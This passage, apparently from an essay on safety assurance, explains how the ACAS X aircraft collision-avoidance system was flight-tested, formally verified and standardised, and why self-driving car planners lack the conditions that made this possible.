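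Flight tests followed, with FAA trials in 2013. Other researchers examined the logic mathematically. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved which instructions are safe under stated assumptions about how both aircraft move. They compared their results with a development version of ACAS X and found cases where its instruction conflicted with the proof. A proof covers every state that meets its assumptions, including any in small regions of the table that simulation can miss because few random encounters reach them.

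The American and European standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published requirements for the large-aircraft version in 2018, about a decade after the research began. The FAA then issued a technical standard under which manufacturers can get the equipment approved.

Road traffic lacks several of the conditions that made this possible. ACAS X usually deals with one or two other aircraft, so engineers can calculate and inspect its decisions in advance. A car at a junction may have to consider a dozen road users, which creates too many combinations to tabulate. Most aircraft that ACAS X has to avoid carry transponders that report their altitude, and two equipped aircraft can coordinate by radio so that one climbs and the other descends. Pedestrians don't carry transponders, and drivers signal with a glance or a slight change of speed.

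ACAS X also has a narrower job than a driving planner. Pilots and air traffic control normally keep aircraft apart, so on almost every flight the system doesn't need to issue an alert. A driving planner has to act all the time, and its ordinary choices help create the situations it must later escape. It can't treat doing nothing as safe, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard.

Finally, the aviation industry tests shared decision logic and keeps it for years, whereas each self-driving car maker has its own software and may replace the predictor within months. Each replacement can change which gaps the car enters, and if it does, the old encounter counts no longer describe those gaps.
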